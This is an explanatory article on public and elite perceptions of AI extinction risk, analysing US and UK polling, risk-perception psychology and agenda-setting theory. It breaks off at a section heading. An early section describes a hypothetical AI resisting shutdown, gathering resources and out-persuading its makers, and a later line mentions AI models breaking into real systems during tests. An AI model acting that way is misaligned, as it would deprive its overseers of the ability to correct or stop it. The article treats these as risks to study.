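# Public and elite perception of AI extinction risk: attention, profit and political recognition

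## What does it mean for a danger to be noticed, and why is AI a puzzling case?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. Many people now say this could happen, yet few treat AI as a leading political issue. In a mid-2026 poll of registered US voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Governments have likewise acknowledged the danger more readily than they have limited the technology.

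The two percentages may not contradict each other. A person can think an outcome likely without worrying about it much, or worry about it and still rank it below the cost of living. They can also want a law against it but never vote on that basis. Pollsters ask about each of these attitudes separately, and a danger can score high on one and very low on another.

### What AI extinction risk means

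Writers on AI extinction risk often call it "existential risk", a phrase philosophers use for a wider set of outcomes, including a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that people on both sides of the debate switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", and proposes that "existential" should mainly mean extinction, since most of the discussion is about that.

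Survey questions often cover more than extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) took its question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects machines to run the world while people survive under them could answer with a high number and still think extinction unlikely.

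Swoboda and colleagues find two main routes to extinction in the literature, one of which is accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. In 2022, researchers showed that a system built to invent medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

In the other route, which specialists discuss more, AI systems become more capable than people and pursue aims that people cannot correct. In outline, the argument is that engineers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, much as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever aim the machine ends up with, it has reason to keep running, gather resources and keep that aim unchanged, because doing so makes it more likely to achieve the aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.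 A system that could improve its own abilities might do so repeatedly and quickly surpass people. If its makers then saw it doing the wrong thing and tried to switch it off, it would have reason to resist, and it would be better than they are at planning and persuasion.

Informed people disagree about how likely any of this is. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, does not accept an early step in the argument, that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objects to the attention the subject gets, which she sees as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The researchers who answered the 2023 question gave a median probability of 5%, but a minority gave numbers high enough to raise the mean to 16.2%.

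### Belief, worry, priority, restraint and recognition

Road traffic is a familiar danger for which the different measures give different results. The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts the number of people killed in crashes in 2025 at 1.16 million. About 36,640 of them died in the United States, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency.

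In polling, believing in an outcome means thinking it likely. Most drivers hold some version of this belief about the danger of texting at the wheel. In AAA's *Traffic Safety* (2025), which summarizes a survey of US drivers, 94% called texting or emailing while driving extremely or very dangerous, yet 28% had texted while driving.

Worry means being concerned about the outcome, and it does not always increase with exposure to a danger. The World Risk Poll, a global survey by the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, found that 76% of adults were concerned about serious injury on the road, as The National (2024) reported. People who had been harmed in a crash, or who knew someone who had, worried more than people with no such experience, but people with both kinds of experience worried less. In *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024), the foundation's researchers interpreted this as a sign of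 habituation, with those closest to the harm coming to regard crashes as a fact of life. Fewer people worry about air pollution than about roads, only 53% worldwide, although 99% breathe air that exceeds WHO's limits, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The quiet hazards* (2026).

Priority means ranking a danger above other issues. Pollsters usually use it to gauge salience, which is how much an issue occupies people's attention relative to other issues. Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Answers to such questions depend a good deal on the subject they ask about. In the latest World Risk Poll, 14% of respondents named road accidents as the greatest risk to their own safety in daily life, more than any other specific risk. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*,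 found that US voters' top political priorities in October were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

People can agree that a danger should be a priority without putting it ahead of other issues. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they did not have to weigh it against anything else. A question that limits respondents to two answers, like The Argument's, makes them choose among issues.

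Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping a technology, whether by law, agreement or voluntary choice. Support for it depends on what is being limited. AAA found that 79% of drivers back a ban on hand-held phones, but only 40% back limits on hands-free use and 46% back speed cameras on residential streets. About half had driven 15 miles per hour over the speed limit in the past month. Speeding contributes to nearly 30% of US road deaths, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) notes that automated enforcement reduces speeding crashes but remains fairly unpopular. Drivers seem more willing to accept limits on habits they condemn than on habits they share, though three survey items are weak evidence for a general pattern.

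A danger is politically recognised when people in office treat it as real and as their responsibility. Recognition ranges from a mention in a speech to a binding limit, and governments recognise road deaths across that whole range. In July 2026 they adopted a United Nations declaration that reaffirms the goal of halving road deaths and serious injuries by 2030, and they have long enforced speed limits and licensing rules at home. The global road death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, while the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. So governments can act on a danger even if it does not top the list of voters' concerns.

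All of these measures apply to elites as well as to the public. Elites here are the legislators, officials, leading researchers, company leaders and senior staff whose views carry unusual weight in decisions. A minister may privately believe in a danger and do nothing about it in office, so evidence of what elites think does not by itself show recognition.

AI has a different profile from roads. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Together with The Argument's figures, these results suggest that many people worry about the threat and even more support at least one mild form of restraint, but considerably fewer expect it to happen and very few treat it as a priority. The two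 polls used different questions and samples some months apart, so the gaps between the figures are rough. The order is still plausible, because people can reasonably worry about something they think will probably not happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

### Useful to whom?

People tolerate road deaths partly because cars are useful, and people often make the same point about AI. "Benefit" can mean three things here, which writers often fail to distinguish.

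A technology's usefulness can affect how dangerous it seems to the people who use it. In an October 2025 survey by the polling company YouGov, 85% of people who had tried AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Researchers use the term "perceived benefit" for how much good a person thinks a technology does, for themselves or for society. Perceived benefit is linked to perceived danger by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall feeling of liking or disliking it. Someone who enjoys a chatbot may therefore rate AI as safer without having learned anything about its safety.

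A product's profit to its maker is separate from its value to users. A company can lose money on a product that its users love, or earn a great deal from one that they would happily give up. The broader term, commercial stake, means the money that a person, company or government stands to gain if a technology spreads and to lose if it is limited. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. A limit on AI at that point would have hurt their investors as well as the companies. Employees who hold shares also have a commercial stake, as does a government that counts on the tax revenue.

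AI can also give a state an economic or military advantage. Huamani describes both companies as racing to stay ahead of Chinese developers, a race that the Trump administration has been keen to win. A government that wants this advantage may resist limits on AI if it expects a rival to keep developing it, even if its own citizens find AI useless and its companies earn nothing from it.

Each kind of benefit gives a different group a reason to resist restraint, but a measure can threaten one benefit without threatening the others. Some campaigners have built their case on this. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, as compatible with AI tools for medicine, energy and education. On this view, the ban would stop the companies'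 race while users gave up little. The argument works only if developers can build the tools people want without also approaching superintelligence, and people who expect both to come from the same general-purpose systems will doubt that they can.

### How the idea reached a wide public

For decades the discussion stayed mostly among specialists. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that improves itself. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote about the intermediate goals such a machine would have, and Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014.

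The risk of extinction from AI came to public attention in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank and campaign group, circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said he would leave Google, mainly to be free to criticise it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

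The list of signatories made the news. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three companies building AI had endorsed a warning about it, though Meta's leaders had not. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion.

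The 2023 statement is a single sentence that gives no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it, including people with a large commercial stake. Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The statement presented AI as a threat to survival but didn't propose any such measures.

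In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis about superintelligence. When Soares spoke about it at Harvard in March 2026, the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about the book, and Soares co-wrote the study that reported their estimates.

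On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed within weeks. They ranged from Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin's announcement lists no head of a leading AI company among the notable signatories, perhaps because the statement asked for a ban. The announcement also puts extinction last among its concerns, after lost jobs, lost liberties and national security, so a signature is good evidence that someone supports restraint but weaker evidence that they believe AI could cause extinction.

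The public dispute of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The dispute is probably the closest AI extinction risk has come so far to having a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that brings a problem to public and political attention. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of matching a model's behaviour to what people want), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The security specialists who spoke to Hall (2026) for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* considered that summer's incidents, in which AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests, a faster version of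 a problem they already knew how to work on.

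## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much depends on the question?

In 2026, pollsters variously reported that 27%, 45%, 63% and 73% of Americans expected or feared that AI might end humanity. Opinion probably shifted during the year, but much of the spread comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they offered.

### The polls of 2026

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of September, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. With "could" and "potentially" in the question, even someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can easily say they are concerned.

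Respondents may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than a machine acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But a forced choice doesn't show how many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

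The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Both articles round the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk up to about two thirds. Excluding those who chose "moderate" leaves 37%. Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because a person can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without thinking that it will.

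When The Argument polled registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said extinction was likely. Politico's figure may have been higher, at 37%, because opinion changed over the summer, because "likely" is a stronger word than the one Politico used, or because Politico polled all adults.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want that for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence of how many expect extinction.

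None of these polls has a long history, but since 2023 YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table lists results from YouGov (2023) in April, YouGov (2023) in November, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reported the 2024 survey, and YouGov (2026).

| Survey dates | Adults | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
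|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The latest survey has a margin of error of plus or minus 3.8 points, so the dip in 2024 is probably real, but the one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 is too small to indicate a change. Worry by this measure was about the same after three years of rapid progress in AI.

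Concern then rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by YouGov in September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44% over the same period.

Neither group came near Quinnipiac's 73%, so the alarm of September can't explain the whole gap between the two pollsters. Wording must explain part of it, since "will cause the end" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". The option of not answering must also explain part of it. In April, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Excluding the unsure respondents would have raised YouGov's April figure to about 54%.

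YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also grew in Britain that month, after the same industry warnings. The more detailed British evidence is from 2024 and is based on a very different kind of question.

### How the format moves the answer

Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, pointed out in April 2023 that people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It therefore asked 2,444 Americans a separate question about how much they worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all. In a YouGov poll that month, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so many of them probably did not worry about it much in daily life.

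Asking about the likelihood of extinction avoids some of this ambiguity, but the answers depend heavily on the time limit. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, with no deadline given. Rethink Priorities set deadlines and found that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. "Moderately" may be a slightly higher bar than "somewhat", but the drop from 22% to 9% came only from the shorter deadline.

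How likely people think a threat is can also differ from how much it concerns them for reasons unrelated to AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Presumably many believers do not fear the end of the world.

Some pollsters attach a condition to the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards can agree with that without being worried, and "significant harm" covers much more than extinction.

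People express more concern about human extinction when a question names a cause. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race before they saw any list of threats, and 66% were later concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is logically odd, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov attributes it to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the general outcome that includes it. The effect may be small for AI. In February and March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, only four points below the figure it found for AI a few weeks later.

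Far fewer people name AI when they choose from a list of threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% chose robots or AI. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice from five named threats in 2023, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war. Belief that AI could end humanity may still be widespread, because someone who gives it a 20% chance of doing so will leave it off the list if three other threats seem worse.

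Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 9% of the British public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. In a 2023 YouGov survey that did provide a list, 17% of British respondents chose AI.

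The list seems to have raised the figure for AI in particular. Fewer people chose climate change from YouGov's list than named it in free answers (38% against 58%), partly because most people ticked about two items on the list but wrote down three in free answers. Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for why AI did better on the list. People may find extinction from AI plausible once a pollster mentions it but never think of it on their own. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and feel more comfortable choosing it when it is listed.

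The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit interested in public awareness of such dangers, has asked samples of 300 Americans a similar open question. Otto, writing for the group, reports that the share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The margin of error on the latest figure is about five points, so chance could easily explain the step from 12% to 15% but not the whole rise. Otto calls the method rough, says some participants plainly do not take the questions seriously, and puts little weight on the 24% by itself.

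This rise is compatible with YouGov's flat trend because the two questions measure different changes. In 2023, nearly half of Americans already expressed concern when a pollster raised the subject, and that share barely changed in three years. Over roughly the same period, more of them began to think of AI unprompted. The idea became more familiar, but it apparently didn't persuade many more people before September 2026.

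### Why the typical answer is hard to define

Pollsters can also ask people to estimate the probability. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, though their most common answer was about 1% (Elsey and Moss).

Suppose ten people estimate the risk at 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 50% and 80%. The most common answer is 1%. The median, which has half the group on either side, is 15%, midway between 10% and 20%. The mean is about 25% because a few high answers pull it up, as they did among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. "The typical person thinks the danger is negligible" and "half of people put it above 15%" are both fair descriptions of this group.

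These ten people's answers could also produce most of the headlines of 2026. If everyone who puts the risk at 5% or more calls themselves concerned, a pollster will report that 70% are concerned. If people start calling the risk "moderate" at 20%, half the group will report a moderate risk. Only one of the ten thinks extinction is more likely than not. These cut-offs are invented, and nobody knows where real respondents draw them, which is a good reason to ask for numbers. But an answer of 50% can mean either an even chance or "no idea".

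### Which answers to believe

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, and polling on AI shows signs of it. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 61% called it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, Android Central reported. Five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Some people may have changed their minds, but a simpler explanation is that a fair number will answer "somewhat likely" to either statement.

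When asked to rate threats, some people will evidently express concern about almost any catastrophe. In YouGov's 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats listed. When people could pick at most three threats in 2025, 2% picked aliens. The figures for AI must include some of these responses, but nobody can say how many, because some people who say they worry about every threat really do.

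Leading questions are a smaller problem than critics first suspected. In its original survey in April 2023, YouGov mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. A few days later, it ran a second poll of 1,000 people without that passage, asking about AI alongside other threats and letting people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, a total of 46% were concerned, so the earlier wording does not explain the level of concern. The comparison does not test whether people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, because both versions invited agreement in the same direction.

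A middle option changes results in a more predictable way. Roser compared five recent surveys of American attitudes to AI in general, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked people in March to choose between more harm and more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. So the middle option reduced the optimistic share far more than the pessimistic share. In Politico's poll on extinction, the middle answer increased the worried share instead, because journalists counted the 26% who said "moderate" as worried.

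Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless or joking respondents distort estimates of rare opinions the most, especially among the young. Most polling on belief in AI extinction relies on volunteers. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, and both Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory found their participants on Prolific, an online pool of people who take part in studies.

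Volunteers cannot be the main reason why so many Americans say they worry, though. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and it got the highest figure of all. (People may be readier to agree with a voice on the telephone than with a web form, so its method is not free of bias either.)

Comparisons are more reliable than absolute levels. Nuclear war or nuclear weapons ranked well ahead of AI in every question format that covered both: concern, likelihood, choice from a list and free recall. Those polls all predate September 2026, but AI would have had to rise a great deal since then to close the gap. More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five of Roser's surveys. Pew's ratio of negative to positive views also rose, from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, although Pew introduced the question slightly differently in 2021.

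A large minority of Americans, and possibly a majority, express concern about human extinction from AI when a pollster raises the subject. Far fewer bring it up themselves. A claim such as "two thirds of Americans think AI could destroy humanity" is much less certain, because it depends on how one reads the word "moderate".

### Who worries, and is it becoming partisan?

In 2023 the clearest divide was age. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. Concern had fallen among the young and risen among the old, while the national figure had stayed steady. Each age group in the later survey had only 200 to 300 members, so either figure could be off by about eight points, but that is too little to explain why a 30-point gap disappeared.

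Nobody seems to have established why. In 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never did. Early concern may therefore have been linked to early familiarity with AI, which has since spread to older people. That could explain why concern rose among older people, but not why it fell among younger people. Even so, in August 2025, 21% of under-30s picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of over-65s.

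Differences between other groups are small. In April 2026, 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned. Graduates were about as likely to be concerned as people without a degree, but they were more often "not at all concerned" (21% against 13%) and less often unsure. In 2025, Clearer Thinking, a site that runs psychological studies, found that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in how much people worried about AI in general. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

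Until recently, party also mattered little for concern about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, with independents lowest at 38%. The order was reversed on the 2025 list, where 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. This is probably because respondents had only three choices. Most Democrats (56%) used one on climate change, and many used another on a pandemic. Only 12% of Republicans chose climate change, so most had that choice free for another threat. Elsey and Moss found a similar pattern in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to mention AI and among the least likely to mention climate change, and they tentatively offer the same explanation.

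The September polls show wider political gaps. YouGov's figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, a gap of 17 points, whereas the two groups were almost level in 2023. In a survey for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). One plausible reason is that voters take cues from politicians they trust. The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treats AI as an economic priority.

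The change may be smaller than it looks. The Economist's question covered every kind of AI risk, including lost jobs, so its 24-point gap is weak evidence of a divide over extinction. Liberals and conservatives also tend to differ more than Democrats and Republicans, because each party includes many moderates. The four-point gap between parties in April therefore can't be compared directly with the 17-point gap between ideologies in September. In Politico's poll, taken the same month, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Equal shares of both groups were "almost certain".

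The parties have not yet become known for opposite positions either. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party handles AI better, although 67% disapprove of Trump's performance on it. So far the gap has opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of concern stayed about the same. On climate change, by contrast, the two parties' voters already gave very different answers on YouGov's 2025 list. A fall in concern among conservatives would be a clearer sign that AI extinction risk was becoming similarly partisan, but YouGov recorded a change of one point among them between 2023 and September 2026.

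## Why do some hazards win attention while others do not?

From 2023 to the spring of 2026, AI improved rapidly while public worry about extinction stayed roughly level. Then one researcher resigned, and within two days senators were commenting on the danger. AI did not suddenly become more dangerous that week, so the jump in attention needs another explanation. Psychologists and political scientists offer several, though they developed most of them by studying hazards that had already killed people.

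### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of psychometric studies in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two main scales. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and if the people who bear the risk are not the ones who gain from it. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both scales.

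Public concern about a hazard depended mostly on dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings instead followed the number of deaths per year. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, put nuclear power first and motor vehicles second, while professional risk assessors put motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th.

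Extinction from AI should score near the top of both scales, because it would kill everyone, including people who never chose to use AI, and nobody has seen it happen. Chatbots should score far lower on dread, since people choose to use them and most users find them helpful. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), most people experience AI as a cleverer Google search, while many of those building it fear that it could destroy humanity. How people rate "AI" will therefore depend on whether they think of chatbots or extinction. Everyday use may also make AI feel familiar without showing people how a superintelligent system would behave.

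Like most polls on AI, the psychometric studies measure reactions to a hazard that a researcher has named, so they provide little evidence of how often people think about AI unprompted. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also objected that the scales predict a hazard's average rating much better than any one person's rating of it. He estimated that they explain only about a fifth of the variation between individuals.

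### How examples and news spread concern

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether K appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is more often the third letter.

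The same habit affects judgements about danger. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a local flood, and that take-up then gradually fell back to its old level. People outside the flooded area who watched the same local television stations also bought more, but their increase was about a third as large.

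Although neither nuclear war nor AI has caused human extinction, people can picture Hiroshima but cannot recall a comparable AI disaster. This may help explain why far fewer people mention AI than nuclear war when pollsters ask them to write down likely causes of extinction.

Gallagher's television viewers learned about a flood from the news, and news coverage can worry far more people than a hazard harms. In September 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned clinic and sold it to a scrapyard. The caesium contaminated 249 people and killed four. After dramatic news coverage, more than 100,000 residents queued for radiation checks. Buyers shunned the region's farm produce, and its wholesale value fell by half within two weeks, although nobody found contamination in it.

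In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) described how public concern about a hazard grows or fades. Journalists, scientists, officials and campaigners pass on information about an event, each choosing what to stress and what to leave out. The public responds to the version that reaches it, and that response can have further effects, such as lost sales or new laws, which then become news. The people who pass on the information can also dampen concern, as happens with most road deaths. Because the account allows for both strong and weak reactions, it is useful for describing an episode but hard to test.

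### How politics takes up a problem, and drops it

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to a problem tends to move through a cycle. At first only specialists and interest groups care about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. People gradually learn how much money and sacrifice a solution would require, and many grow discouraged or bored. Finally, attention falls and stays lower for a long time, though the agencies and laws created during the alarm often survive. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when only a minority suffers from the problem and when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and AI fits the second condition well.

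In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon used 247 interviews with people in and around US health and transport policy to study why governments take up a problem at one time and not another. He concluded that problems, policy proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. Policy change becomes likely when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable political conditions coincide. These moments are short, so advocates need to have their proposals ready.

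Disasters can create these moments. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time.

Birkland found that an event's consequences depended a good deal on who was ready to use it. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill law for well over a decade. Environmental groups were quick to use the spill, and the Oil Pollution Act passed the next year. A community of engineers and seismologists pressed for safer buildings to withstand earthquakes. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them.

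Voters may encourage this preference for relief. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but the study found no such gain for spending on preparation. It also estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

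Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) argue in *Preventing Prevention* that it can be reasonable for voters not to reward prevention, because they often cannot tell useful prevention from waste. Whether or not voters are being reasonable, politicians have less incentive to prevent disasters when voters don't reward it. The incentive is weaker still for extinction, since nobody would be left to receive relief and prevention is the only help a government could offer.

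### Why rare catastrophes are a special case

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called this kind of neglect "the tragedy of the uncommons" in a 2016 article with that title. Societies can learn to manage a common problem such as overfishing because they see it happen repeatedly. Wiener argued that they neglect very rare catastrophes partly because people have no examples to recall, so the availability heuristic leads them to underestimate the risk. He also cited mass numbing, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims, and sometimes to shrink as that number rises. He added that the threat of later punishment by courts and voters will not deter carelessness if the catastrophe would destroy the courts and voters too.

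Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the opposite of what Slovic found for nuclear power. The evidence on AI does not clearly support this. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a lower probability than the median American, even though the researchers were asked about other outcomes as well as extinction. Wiener's prediction fits attention better, since specialists had discussed the danger for decades before most people heard of it.

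The economist and politician Andrew Leigh makes a related argument in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). A country that reduces the risk of extinction protects every other country too, so each government has reason to hope that others will pay. Future generations have the most to lose but cannot vote. Prevention costs money immediately, while its success may never be visible.

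Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The result depends on the assumed probability of extinction and on how much spending would reduce it. But if Jones's assumptions are even roughly right, governments are spending too little to protect people alive now.

### September 2026

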